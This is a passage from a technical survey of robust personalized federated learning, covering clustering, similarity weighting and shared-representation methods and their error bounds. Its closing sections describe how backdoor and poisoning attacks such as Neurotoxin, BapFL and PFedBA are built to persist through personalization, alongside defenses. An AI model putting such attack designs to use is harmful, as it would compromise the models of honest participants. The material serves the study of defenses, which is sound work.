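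The theorem does not explain this success. With 200 attackers among 400 clients, β is 50% and δ is 12.5%, so the attackers outnumber each honest group four to one. The theorem requires β to be at most of order δ. Even at the smallest separation it permits, the attack term alone would be about four times the variance of a client's own gradient.

The choice of attacks is a more likely explanation. A very large gradient falls outside any reasonable radius, so the client replaces it with the center. Early in training, when gradients are long, a reversed gradient is also far from the original. Neither attack resembles the most damaging one under the theorem, in which attackers stay just inside the radius. With four attackers for every honest member of a group, that attack could move the center much farther. The experiment shows that the method can ignore many obvious attackers, but it does not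 test the bound.

### The cost of comparing every pair of clients

Federated-Clustering has the same two drawbacks as the interpolated algorithm of Allouah and colleagues. Communication grows with the square of the number of clients, and attackers receive every honest client's personal model. With 300 clients, each round involves sending 89,700 copies of models and as many gradients in return. Werner and colleagues accept this much communication because fresh comparisons in every round let a client correct earlier mistakes.

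Random sampling, as in El Mrini and colleagues' method, could reduce the overhead, but each client's sample would have to include enough similar clients. If a quarter of the federation belongs to a client's group, a sample of 16 contains about four members of that group.

Werner and colleagues propose a variant, Momentum-Clustering, that needs only about n messages per round. Each client computes gradients only at its own model and sends the server a running average of them, called its momentum. The server applies Threshold-Clustering to all the momentums, starting from the previous round's centers, and sends each client the center of its group. Since momentums change slowly, a mistake in one round does less harm to the next.

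But the proof for Momentum-Clustering needs a stronger assumption. Federated-Clustering allows members of a group to have different losses as long as the same parameters minimize all of them, while Momentum-Clustering requires their momentums to follow the same distribution at every training step. The server must also set the number of groups in advance, so the method again computes one update per group.

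Momentum-Clustering does not need growing batches, but attackers still slow it down more than noise does. Its bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{E_0}{T}}+\frac{\beta\sigma\Delta}{(T E_0)^{1/4}},\qquad E_0=\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta n}+\frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta}.$$

With the same values as before (σ = 1, Δ = 8, a group of 75 among 300) and 10,000 rounds, the part without attackers is about 0.004, compared with 0.01 for training alone. With 5% attackers, the attackers' part adds about 0.066. These figures leave out constants, but the attackers' part falls more slowly as training continues, so it dominates in long runs.

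### Similarity weights computed by the server

The server can also compute a separate average for each client without any exchange between clients. *FedCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) weights the other clients by how similar their updates are to that client's own. Let c_ki be the cosine similarity between the updates of clients k and i. In the model it builds for client k, the server reserves a fixed share for client k itself and gives each other client i a weight proportional to e^(αc_ki), where α sets how selective the weighting is. With α = 10, a client with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with 0.1. No weight is exactly zero, and an attacker who sends an extreme enough model could still do damage, so FedCAP also needs a limit on the size of updates.

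Each client starts the round from a different model, which makes raw updates hard to compare. The server therefore reconstructs each client's full model and subtracts a common reference, the plain average of all clients' models. Li, Wang and colleagues call this step calibration. It also exposes attackers who scale up an update without changing its direction. Suppose a client's starting model lies at (3, 0) relative to the reference and an honest update would be (0, 1), which makes the calibrated update (3, 1). If an attacker multiplies the update by 20, its cosine similarity with the honest update is still 1 before calibration. After calibration, the attacker's update is (3, 20), and the similarity is about 0.45.

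The server permanently removes any client whose calibrated update is longer than a fixed threshold. The weighting helps detect attackers because they receive models built mostly from other attackers' models. These models get worse each round, and the attackers' updates grow until they exceed the threshold. Finally, each honest client trains a personal model with Ditto's squared penalty, which here pulls the personal model toward the one the server built for that client.

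In the main tests, 30% of clients were malicious. The tests used three datasets: CIFAR-10 images split among 20 clients with two classes each, handwritten characters split among 100 clients in three groups, and motion sensor readings from 36 users' devices. Under six attacks, FedCAP's accuracy stayed within about 1.6 points of its level without attackers on all three datasets. Its largest difference from other methods was on the handwritten characters under ALIE, which keeps its changes within the natural variation of honest updates. FedCAP reached 85.2% accuracy there, while plain averaging and six robust methods, including the median and FLTrust, all fell to 2.9%.

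Removing parts of FedCAP in an experiment on CIFAR-10 shows which of them provide the protection. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the min-max attack, malicious clients send updates that are no farther from any honest update than honest updates are from one another. In inner-product manipulation, they try to turn the average against the honest direction.

| Parts used | No attack | ALIE | Min-max | Inner-product manipulation |
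|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity weights | 83.5 | 78.7 | 48.8 | 83.1 |
| Similarity weights and calibration | 85.1 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| Personal models with a penalty | 82.7 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 11.0 |
| All parts | 85.6 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

Similarity weights alone failed against the min-max attack, so giving each client its own average is not enough to defend against attackers. The similarity measure must also separate attackers from honest clients, which here required the common reference. But that reference is a plain average, so any attacker the server has not removed can shift it.

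The server never removed an honest client in these tests, and it caught every attacker in most of them. Under ALIE, however, it missed all the attackers on CIFAR-10 and the motion data and 63% of those on the handwritten characters, because their updates never grew long enough to be detected. Accuracy still fell by less than a point on average, since these attackers had little weight in the honest clients' models.

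Li, Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the method would struggle to exploit it, because calibration changes what the attacker sent and the server builds a different model for every client. They leave tests of such attackers and a theoretical analysis to future work, and prove nothing about how much damage attackers can do.

### Choosing collaborators as training proceeds

A fixed rule for similarity ignores the fact that a client's needs change. Early in training, almost any other client can point it in roughly the right direction. Near the end, only very similar clients can. Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*, base the choice on this difference. If g_i is client i's own gradient at its current model and g_k is client k's gradient at the same model, their similarity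 is

$$r_{ik}=\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{\|g_k-g_i\|^2}{\|g_i\|^2}\right\}.$$

Client i uses client k's gradient only when the difference between the two is smaller than client i's own gradient. Suppose client k's gradient is always 2 lower than client i's. When client i's gradient is 10, the similarity is 0.96. When it is 4, the similarity is 0.75, and when it falls to 2, client i stops using client k's gradient. In one version of the method, every client above a similarity threshold counts equally, apart from differences in noise. In another, a client's weight rises continuously with its similarity and falls with the noise in its gradients.

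Philippenko and colleagues prove that the number of steps a client needs to reach a given accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the number of clients similar enough to help at that accuracy. Their theorems do not require clients to fall into groups. As the target accuracy rises, fewer clients qualify, and a client whose data match nobody else's ends up training alone. In an experiment with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, the version with a threshold reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for training alone.

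None of the theorems covers adversarial clients. They assume that every client returns a noisy but unbiased gradient of a real loss, and the experiments include no attackers. Philippenko and colleagues only assert, in a remark on the work's broader impact, that choosing collaborators adaptively makes learning more robust to adversaries.

The rule offers some protection when clients have exact gradients. If the difference between two gradients is shorter than the client's own gradient, the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. An accepted attacker could therefore slow a client's progress, but small steps would still reduce the client's loss. In practice, clients have only noisy estimates, which become unreliable when their own gradients are small. The method also sets the weights using gradients from different batches than the ones it then averages, and in the experiments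 clients recomputed the weights only occasionally. The method doesn't limit what a client sends after passing the comparison.

Kiselman and Levy (2026), in *SP-CACW*, take the view of a single client that wants the best model for itself. They choose the weights that minimize a bound on that client's training error. Under simplifying assumptions, the best weight for another client is proportional to

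$$\frac{\max\{0,\;c-\|b_k\|^2\}}{\sigma_k^2},$$

where b_k is the difference between the two clients' true gradients, σ_k² is the noise in client k's gradients, and c is a cutoff. A slightly different client with very little noise can therefore be more useful than a similar one with noisy gradients.

When clients form two clearly separate groups, this weighting removes the σ³/Δ term from the error bound of Werner and colleagues. In the running example without attackers, the bound on the training error becomes about a third as large. However, this result assumes the best possible weights and fixed differences between clients. Kiselman and Levy estimate those differences with running averages during training, and their analysis of the estimates also assumes that the differences stay fixed. Their analysis does not consider adversarial clients, which can change their behavior at any time.

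All these methods judge clients by their parameters or gradients. Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Space*, argue that this is unreliable because two models with similar parameters can make very different predictions. In their method, LIGHTYEAR, clients send their models directly to one another. Each client evaluates the models it receives on its private validation data and averages only those that agree with its own model. The agreement score uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how small changes in a network's parameters change its predictions.

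A server could not make this comparison because it has no access to the clients' data. But every client has to receive and evaluate every other client's model, so Konstantin and colleagues recommend the method for settings such as medical imaging, where there are few clients and reliability matters most. They report better results than nine other methods on five datasets. They consider two attacks, random noise and sign flipping, as well as faulty clients that send untrained models. All three tend to change a model's predictions conspicuously.

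### Limiting each message to one bit

PRoBit+, the one-bit method of Lan and colleagues described earlier, limits what any client can send instead of choosing which clients to trust. The server computes one aggregate for everyone rather than a separate average for each client, and personalization comes only from a penalty like Ditto's. Unlike similarity weights alone, PRoBit+ has a guarantee against attackers that covers any message they might send.

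That guarantee limits the expected shift in each parameter to 2βb, where b is the limit on honest updates, but these shifts add up across parameters. With b = 0.01 and 10% attackers, the limit is 0.002 per parameter, which allows a total Euclidean distance of 2 across a million parameters.

To keep individual examples private, clients have to make their bits more random, which requires a larger b and so loosens the limit on attackers. The best b also changes during training, so Lan and colleagues let the server adjust it by majority vote on whether clients' losses are rising or falling. Because attackers could lie in that vote, the tests against attackers used a fixed b.

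In those tests, PRoBit+ was generally less accurate than a geometric median of full updates. When 10% of clients attacked by flipping the signs of their updates, PRoBit+ reached 51.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.2% for the geometric median. On Fashion MNIST, attackers who coordinated to cancel out the honest updates reduced its accuracy to 42.0%, compared with 76.1% for the geometric median. PRoBit+ sends one thirty-second as much data, so compression explains part of the difference. Lan and colleagues plan to have clients update only part of the network to improve robustness and reduce communication further.

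## Sharing feature layers and keeping the final layer private

A client can also personalize its model by sharing only some layers of the network. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (September 2026), Toso and colleagues use this as a defense against malicious clients. They argue that the server should robustly aggregate only what clients have in common, and that each client should fit the rest to its own data. The clients share the representation, the layers that turn an input into features. Each client keeps its own head, the final layer that turns features into a prediction.

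With private heads, two people who finish the same sentence differently can share features, such as the sentence's topic and grammar, and still get different predictions. Other clients cannot see a client's head or change it directly, whereas they do see personal models in the interpolated algorithm and Federated-Clustering. Communication also stays low because each client exchanges messages only with the server.

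### Why honest clients agree once their heads fit

Collins, Hassani and colleagues developed the underlying training method for federations without attackers in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021). For a linear version of the problem with d input variables and n clients, they proved that each client needs on the order of d/n + log n examples, compared with d for a client that trains alone. With 1,000 variables and 100 clients, that is about 15 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

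Toso and colleagues replace the server's average with a robust rule. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends the current representation to the clients.
2. Each client holds the representation fixed and fits its head to its own data.
3. The client then holds the head fixed and uses a second batch of examples to compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the representation.
4. It sends the server a running average of these gradients. Adversarial clients can send anything.
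5. The server combines the messages with a robust rule and updates the representation.

Fitting the head first brings the honest gradients closer together. Suppose each input is a point in a plane, and only its position along one particular direction matters for the prediction. All honest clients share this direction, but client i gives it its own weight h_i. The representation has a single parameter, the angle of the direction it uses, which is currently off by an angle a. If inputs vary equally in all directions, client i's best head is h_i cos a, and its gradient with respect to the angle is

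$$g_i=h_i^2\,\sin(2a).$$

Two clients with weights of 1 and −1 need opposite predictions for every input, but they send the same gradient. A client with a weight of 2 sends a gradient four times as large with the same sign. When the angle is off by 30 degrees, the three gradients are 0.87, 0.87 and 3.46, and their spread is 1.5. When it is off by 3 degrees, the spread is 0.02. At the right angle all three gradients are zero, so a robust rule with a finite κ must return zero whatever the attackers send. If the clients shared one complete model instead, the first two clients' gradients would differ by the same amount at every parameter setting.

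The same reasoning applies to larger networks. A client's gradient for the shared layers is proportional to its prediction errors. With the right features and a well-fitted head, those errors come only from label noise. Private heads therefore create the favorable case described earlier, in which one set of parameters fits every honest client, but only for the shared layers.

### An earlier proof of convergence under attack

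Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Personalized Federated Learning*, had already proved that this kind of training can converge despite attackers. They call a problem "overpersonalized" if there is a shared part θ\* with which every client can reach its lowest possible loss by adjusting only its private parameters. Honest gradients for the shared part then all vanish at θ\*. With a suitable robust rule, the shared part after R rounds satisfies

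$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\theta_R-\theta^*\right\|^2\le\left(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{2}\right)^{R}\left\|\theta_0-\theta^*\right\|^2 ,$$

where η is the step size and μ measures how strongly honest gradients point back toward θ\*. The error shrinks by a constant factor in every round and leaves no remainder, however much the clients' data differ.

If clients compute exact gradients and many of them are honest, the theorem requires the attackers' share to be below about μ/(2cℓ), where c depends on the robust rule and ℓ measures how quickly honest gradients diverge with distance from θ\*. With c = 1 and ℓ ten times as large as μ, the limit is about 5%.

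The theorem also requires the noise in an honest client's gradient to vanish when the gradient does. This can happen when a network fits all its training examples perfectly, but not when clients keep drawing new examples with noisy labels. The result therefore shows how well training minimizes the loss on clients' existing data, but does not bound the error on new data.

Mishchenko and colleagues also point out that a suitable split of the parameters always exists, because clients can keep all of them private. That is local-only training, so the difficulty is finding a split that still lets clients help each other. If the gradients of the shared part are almost zero throughout training, clients are probably keeping too many parameters private. Mishchenko and colleagues found no equally clear sign that clients are keeping too few private, and they left open how to choose the split.

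Keeping other parts of the model private can work better than keeping the final layer private. In a test on landmark photographs without attackers, Mishchenko and colleagues reached 51.4% accuracy with a single model, 55.2% with private final layers and 64.9% with private adapters added to a shared network. They suggest personalizing the first layers when clients' inputs differ, for example when hospitals use different scanners.

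*Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (Singh and Vaswani, 2023) also gives an alternating method that withstands adversarial clients. Its guarantees cover the number of examples and the amount of communication, but for the linear problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from measurements of its columns.

### The 2026 bound and what a single model leaves behind

Toso and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear representations and limited, noisy data. They assume that each honest client's labels equal a private linear function of shared features, plus noise with variance of order σ². In every round, each client uses one batch of m new examples for the head and another for the representation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound after T rounds is

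$$Q\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\kappa\,c_\sigma\,p}{m(n-f)}+\frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2\max(p,\,rq)}{m}+\left(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{n-f}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T}.$$

Q is the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient for the representation, averaged over the rounds. The representation has p parameters and produces r features, and each head computes q outputs from those features.

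- Δ₀/√T is the effect of starting with the wrong representation, and it fades as training continues.
- The term with m(n − f) reflects noise that honest clients average out together, so it shrinks with more honest clients as well as more examples. The factor c_σ depends on the noise and on the size of the predictions.
- The term with max(p, rq)/m comes from attackers who exploit the differences that limited data create between honest gradients.
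- The term with σ_g² comes from estimating gradients on small batches, and it also fades with more rounds.

None of these terms depends on how much the honest clients' models differ, so none corresponds to κΓ, the lasting error in the earlier bound for a single model, where Γ measures how far apart the honest clients' true parameters are.

In their companion paper on regression, Toso and colleagues show that if all honest clients have the same true parameters, Γ is zero and a single model's error vanishes with enough rounds and data. This holds for any fixed κ, provided that clients use large enough batches, and a similar result holds for nonlinear regression. Clients that hardly differ therefore have little to gain from private heads. By contrast, the theorem for shared representations requires κ to be below a fixed limit, and Toso and colleagues leave open whether larger batches could replace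 that limit too.

Their analysis of linear regression also makes it possible to separate the harm done by attackers from the poor fit of a single model. With unlimited data and inputs that vary equally in every direction, it implies that a single model's average squared distance from the honest clients' true parameters is at most

$$(1+\kappa)\,\frac{\Gamma}{2}.$$

Γ/2 of this remains even without attackers, because one set of parameters cannot match several different ones. With 5 attackers among 55 clients, the lowest possible κ is about 0.11, so attackers would account for at most a tenth of the worst-case error. When attackers are few and the server's rule is near the optimum, private heads help mainly because they fit each client better.

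### The size of the representation

The third term in the bound, κσ²max(p, rq)/m, grows with the size of the network, and adding honest clients shrinks it only if doing so lowers κ. Since p is usually much larger than rq, the term is about κσ²p/m. With κ = 0.1 and m = 1,000, it is 0.01σ² for a representation with 100 parameters and 100σ² for one with a million. The representation in the FEMNIST network that Toso and colleagues tested has about 550,000 parameters, which would give about 55σ².

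The number of clients does not appear because each honest client computes its gradient from its own m examples, which gives noise of order σ²p/m. Averaging over the honest clients would divide this noise by n − f, but a robust rule's error can be κ times the spread of the individual gradients. The same effect appeared in the mean-estimation problem of Allouah and colleagues.

A value of 100σ² makes the bound uninformative, but it doesn't mean training will fail. By the same kind of counting, a client that fitted all p parameters alone would have an error of order σ²p/m, or 1,000σ² in this example, and large networks often predict far better than such counts suggest. The ratio of the two errors is more useful, since the attackers' term is only a fraction κ of the error from fitting the whole representation alone.

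The published bound on prediction error is looser still. It multiplies σ²p/m by 1 + κ + κ² instead of κ, so the term remains even without attackers. This appears to be a simplification, because the coefficients in the proof keep a factor of κ on that term. With that factor kept, the noise that remains without attackers depends on the head's rq parameters and on the part that honest clients average out together.

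It is not clear whether the attackers' term must grow with the network at all. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, study linear regression with d input variables and r shared features, where a fraction ε of the tasks contain arbitrary data. For noise with variance 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, training alone gives an error of √(d/m), measured as an unsquared distance. Outlier tasks add at most

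$$\varepsilon\,r^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac dm}$$

to the error of one of their methods, while their lower bound for any method contains only εr/√m. Since d does not appear in the lower bound's outlier term, a better method or a sharper proof might remove it from the upper bound.

Because of the factor r^(3/2), the upper bound with 10% outlier tasks is better than training alone only if there are at most four shared features. However, the method's error is never of a higher order than the error from training alone. Toso and colleagues prove no such guarantee for their nonlinear method.

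### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that one representation is exactly right for every honest client. If clients need somewhat different features, their gradients no longer vanish at the same point, and attackers can again exploit the differences. Tian and colleagues allow for such differences in the linear case. Their method's error grows by about √r·h, where h measures how far the clients' representations lie from a common one, up to the error of a client training alone.

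The learned representation must also start close to the true one. Toso and colleagues assume that it stays close in every later round, but they do not prove that attackers cannot push it away. They do not describe a specially prepared starting point for their experiments.

Honest clients must differ enough that their heads together use every shared feature. Otherwise they can't recover the full set, as Collins and colleagues explain for the linear case. If no honest client used a feature, their gradients would contain no information about it, and attackers could change it freely. But changing it could do little harm to those clients' ordinary predictions.

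A feature that only a few honest clients need is a greater concern. Toso and colleagues measure diversity with a quantity μ₃, which is small if some direction in the representation affects few honest clients. The permitted κ is proportional to

$$\left(\frac1{\mu_3}+\frac1{\mu_3^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

If only one honest client in 50 uses a feature, μ₃ can be 50 times smaller than if everyone used it. The permitted κ then falls by a factor of 50 to 2,500. Private heads would help the dialect speakers in the earlier example if they needed only different predictions from common features. But if they needed their own features, their gradients would again be unusual, and a robust rule could suppress them.

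Strictly, this condition also excludes the networks in the classification experiments. For μ₃ to be positive, every small change in the representation's parameters must affect some honest client's predictions when the heads stay fixed. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If the weights into such a unit increase slightly and the weights out of it shrink by the same factor, the features stay the same, so μ₃ is zero. A theorem that compared functions instead of parameters might avoid this problem, but the current one does not explain the experimental results.

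Each client must also fit its head exactly, and its data must vary along every feature direction, because otherwise it cannot determine all the head's weights. Halving the smallest variance along these directions can quadruple the required batch size. Mishchenko and colleagues showed that approximate fitting is enough when there are no attackers and the loss is strongly convex in the private parameters. The number of local steps then has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Toso and colleagues leave approximate fitting under attack to future work.

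The theorem also uses new examples in every round. With m = 1,000 and 100 rounds, each client would need 200,000 examples, but each CIFAR-10 client in the experiments had 500 training images.

Finally, the upper limit on κ can be very low, and it shrinks as the number of outputs grows and as features become more sensitive to the parameters. If all the other quantities in the formula were 1, κ could be at most about 0.004 for a task with 62 classes. With the 5 attackers and 50 honest clients in the classification experiments, no rule can have a κ below 0.11.

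### Experiments on images and school examinations

Toso and colleagues compared their method with robust training of a single shared model on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and examination scores from 139 schools in Inner London. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, each with two classes of image. In each round, 5 adversarial clients joined 50 honest ones in the image tasks and 20 honest ones in the school task. The attackers used ALIE or Mimic, and the server used Krum or the trimmed mean after nearest-neighbor mixing.

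The table shows trimmed-mean results averaged over three runs. Krum gave similar results. The image tasks use cross-entropy loss and report accuracy, while the school task reports mean squared error, for which lower is better.

| Task and attack | Single shared model | Shared features, private heads |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mimic | 47.2% | 88.5% |
| FEMNIST, ALIE | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| FEMNIST, Mimic | 70.7% | 92.5% |
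| School scores, ALIE | 0.767 | 0.632 |
| School scores, Mimic | 0.653 | 0.630 |

Across both rules and both attacks, private heads raised accuracy by 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 18.9 to 22.1 points on FEMNIST.

The CIFAR-10 gain overstates the resistance to attack. Each client's images come from only two classes, so its private head has a much easier task than a shared head that must distinguish ten. If the two classes are equally common, random guessing between them would be right about half the time, slightly better than the single model under Mimic. Toso and colleagues do not report the accuracy of clients that train alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the 88.5% comes from collaboration.

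The FEMNIST result is better evidence of protection. When Mishchenko and colleagues tested FEMNIST without attackers, private final layers raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 93.6%. The networks and training procedures differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a better fit to each client's data seems to explain little of the 19 to 22 point difference. The attack, the robust rule's treatment of unusual honest writers, or both probably damaged the single model.

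Toso and colleagues also varied the number of honest FEMNIST clients while keeping five Mimic attackers. With only ten honest clients per round, a third of the updates came from attackers and the lowest possible κ was 1. Accuracy with private heads stayed near 90%, while the single model's accuracy fell sharply. The method can therefore work when κ is much larger than its theorem allows, at least against this attack.

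On the school data, private heads reduced the error by about 17% under ALIE but only 3.5% under Mimic, which was less than the variation between runs. These schools may differ less than the clients in the image tasks. Predicting each school's own average score gave an error of 0.883, not far below the 0.991 from predicting the overall average.

The theory assumes a squared loss, so Toso and colleagues also trained the image classifiers with one. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points on FEMNIST and changed by less than 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. Their guarantee for classification requires the probability of the most likely class to exceed that of the next by at least γ. The share of predictions that differ from the best possible classifier's is then at most twice the squared prediction error divided by γ². If γ is 0.2, guaranteeing that this share is at most 10% requires a squared error of at most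 0.002, which is demanding for a neural network.

Neither Mimic nor ALIE was designed to attack this method. Mimic's copied updates do little harm once honest gradients agree. ALIE shifts each parameter by 1.5 standard deviations of the honest updates, so it also weakens as those updates become more alike. A stronger test would target features that few honest clients use, or try to disrupt the shared representation early in training, before the honest gradients agree. Mimic and ALIE are also untargeted, so the results do not show whether the shared layers can carry a backdoor into every client's model.

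## Whether personalization stops backdoors

The error bounds so far all concern ordinary data, on which a model with a backdoor can still do very well. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with clients sharing feature layers but keeping their heads private. Without attackers, the models reached 92.2% accuracy. When a tenth of the clients planted a backdoor, accuracy was 92.3%, but the models assigned the attackers' chosen label to 99.4% of the images carrying the trigger.

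A bound on ordinary error cannot rule out a backdoor, because inputs with the trigger almost never occur in the data over which that error is averaged. For the same reason, a client cannot find the backdoor by testing its model on held-out examples. If the client uses validation accuracy to set its collaboration level λ or its pull strength λ_D, a global model with a backdoor looks as good as a clean one.

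### What training on clean data leaves in place

A small example shows which kinds of personalization should help. Suppose the attackers want every triggered image to be called an airplane, and the shared layers produce two features. The first, z₁, responds to wings and other real signs of an airplane. The second, z₂, responds only to the trigger and is zero for every ordinary image. The head computes a score for "airplane":

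$$\text{score}=h_1z_1+h_2z_2 .$$

The attackers have trained the global head so that h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 5. An honest client then fine-tunes this head on its own images, where z₂ is always zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so h₂ stays at 5 however long the client trains.

Ditto does no better against this backdoor. The client's own data contain no information about h₂, so any pull toward the global model, however weak, carries the attackers' full change to h₂ into the client's personalized model. Weakening the pull reduces the effect of untargeted attacks but leaves the backdoor intact.

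A client that trains a new head from scratch avoids the backdoor. The shared layers still produce the trigger feature z₂, but the head's weight on it, h₂, stays near its small starting value, so the trigger has almost no effect. This works only when the trigger has a feature of its own. If attackers can make the trigger raise z₁, the feature that indicates airplanes, every head that recognizes airplanes correctly will respond to the trigger.

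In real networks features overlap, so clean training can wear a backdoor down. The example still accounts for much of what the experiments found.

### Attackers who control only their data

In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran 600 experiments with four backdoor attacks and six personalization methods. They used FEMNIST with 200 writers and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. A tenth of the clients took part in each round. A single adversarial client, which controlled only its own data, joined every tenth round, so it supplied about one in 100 updates on CIFAR-10 and one in 200 on FEMNIST.

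The triggers were a small grid in the corner of an image, a faint picture blended over the whole image, a faint wave pattern, and unusual real images, such as images of one airline's planes. When the attacker marked half its CIFAR-10 images, the marked images made up only 0.55% of all training data, but this was enough to backdoor a single shared model. With the blended picture, the attack success rate was 97.5% on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and 76.7% on a smaller network.

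Four of the personalization methods, Ditto, pFedMe, fine-tuning, and FedEM, share the whole model. In FedEM, each client mixes several shared models in its own proportions. Of the four, only pFedMe lowered the backdoor's success rate, which Qin and colleagues attribute to how rarely it updates the global model. When they doubled the number of local training passes, the backdoor's success rate against pFedMe rose by 15%. Fine-tuning for 50 passes over a client's data left the success rate unchanged. Cutting Ditto's pull strength from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the success rate only slightly and slowed training considerably.

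Methods that keep some layers private blocked backdoors much better. With FedRep, the method of Collins and colleagues in which each client keeps its own head, the blended-picture trigger worked less than 20% of the time and the other triggers less than 10%. A model that hasn't been attacked chooses the target class about 10% of the time in tests with ten classes, so FedRep stopped most of these attacks almost completely, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

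FedRep's shared layers still contained the backdoor. When Qin and colleagues plotted the features of images from several clients, most triggered images formed a separate cluster, like inputs with a large z₂ in the example. The honest clients' heads had never learned to connect that cluster with the target class.

Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Bad-PFL*. They used Neurotoxin, an attack that hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes, and it succeeded 28.4% of the time against FedRep. They then froze the shared layers and briefly trained the private heads on a mixture of clean and triggered images, which raised success to 98.7%. In comparison models that nobody had attacked, success stayed near 10%. But the paper describes the training data for that comparison in two ways, so it is hard to say how firmly the comparison rules out that the heads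 learned the trigger by themselves.

They also measured how much of a backdoor Ditto's penalty transfers to the personal models. The Neurotoxin attack succeeded 95.0% of the time against the global model and 69.0% against the personal models. Without the penalty, success against the personal models fell to 10.2%. So the penalty transfers most of the backdoor, whereas in the idealized example it transferred all of it.

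### Private normalization layers

FedBN keeps each client's batch normalization layers, which rescale features inside the network, private. Qin and colleagues found that it kept the success rates of all four attacks below 20% on ResNet-18. They argue that when clients rescale features differently, a trigger that activates certain units in the attacker's model fails to activate the same units in another client's model.

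If FedBN protects clients because their normalization layers differ, the protection should disappear when clients hold similar data, which makes those layers similar too. This happened on ResNet-18, where FedBN gave no protection against the blended picture once all clients had the same mix of images.

Normalization layers contain running averages of the features and a learned scale and shift. When clients kept only the running averages private, the blended attack reached a 90% success rate on ResNet-18. Keeping only the scale and shift private protected clients even better than FedBN did, though it reduced accuracy somewhat on that network.

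### Replacing the head after training

The findings on FedRep suggest a defense that takes little computation and works on models that clients have already trained together. In Simple-Tuning, proposed by Qin and colleagues, each client resets its head to random values and retrains it for ten passes over local data, without changing the other layers. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent.

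| Network and training method | Trigger | Before | Old head fine-tuned | New head trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain averaging | Grid | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| ResNet-18, plain averaging | Blended picture | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Small network, plain averaging | Grid | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
| Small network, plain averaging | Blended picture | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |
| ResNet-18, Ditto | Blended picture | 95.6 | 95.7 | 47.1 |
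| Small network, Ditto | Blended picture | 76.8 | 77.1 | 17.4 |

Fine-tuning the old head had almost no effect on the backdoor's success rate, as the h₂ example suggests. Training a new head from scratch lowered that rate by an average of 56.6 percentage points across all eight combinations of network, method and trigger. Ordinary accuracy usually rose slightly, for example from 78.1% to 80.9% on ResNet-18 with plain averaging.

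But ResNet-18 still classified nearly half of the blended images as the target class. A head trained only on clean images could not have learned the trigger, so the shared layers must have been giving some triggered images features that resemble those of the target class, even though the attacker had not tried to cause this.

### Attackers who control training

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) did try this in *BapFL*. Their attacker controls both how its clients train and what data they use. It changes the shared feature layers while keeping its own head close to an honest one. The attacker aims to make triggered images produce the features of the target class, so that other clients' heads misclassify them without having learned the trigger. In the example, this attack raises z₁.

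The main target was FedPer, which keeps heads private like FedRep but trains the head and the shared layers together. Two of the 50 clients were malicious. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 14.4% of the time when the attacker could only poison data, 37.2% when it also enlarged its updates, and 94.2% when it used BapFL. Accuracy on clean digits remained at about 98.6% with BapFL. The federation, trigger and number of attackers were the same in all three cases, so the comparison is the clearest evidence that control over training matters.

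With two attackers, BapFL succeeded 80.9% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. With one, the rates were 89.7% on MNIST, 73.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 53.5% on CIFAR-10.

These attackers were unusually active, however. Both were always among the five clients that took part in each round, so they supplied 40% of the updates. Attacking every eighth round still worked, but attacking every sixteenth was much less effective unless the attackers also enlarged their updates.

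Sharing fewer layers offers some protection but reduces accuracy. Ye, Chen and colleagues varied how many layers of an 11-layer network the clients shared on CIFAR-10. Going from seven shared layers to six cut the success of the older attacks by more than 40% and lowered accuracy by about 1%, but BapFL still succeeded 58.9% of the time with six. Sharing very few layers weakened the attacks further but made the models much less accurate, as one would expect when clients train almost alone.

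### Triggers chosen to survive personalization

An attacker can also adjust the trigger's pattern so that learning the backdoor requires nearly the same changes to the model as learning the ordinary task, as malicious clients do in PFedBA, an attack developed by Lyu and colleagues. When an honest client then trains on clean data, it tends to strengthen the backdoor rather than weakening it.

Lyu and colleagues tested the backdoor attack PFedBA against ten personalization methods on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of network traffic from household devices. The attackers controlled the data and training of 10 of the 100 clients and could pool their data, but they knew nothing about the honest clients, the server or its defenses. PFedBA succeeded more than 80% of the time in every combination of method and dataset. Its lowest success rate against FedRep was 93.3%, on Fashion-MNIST.

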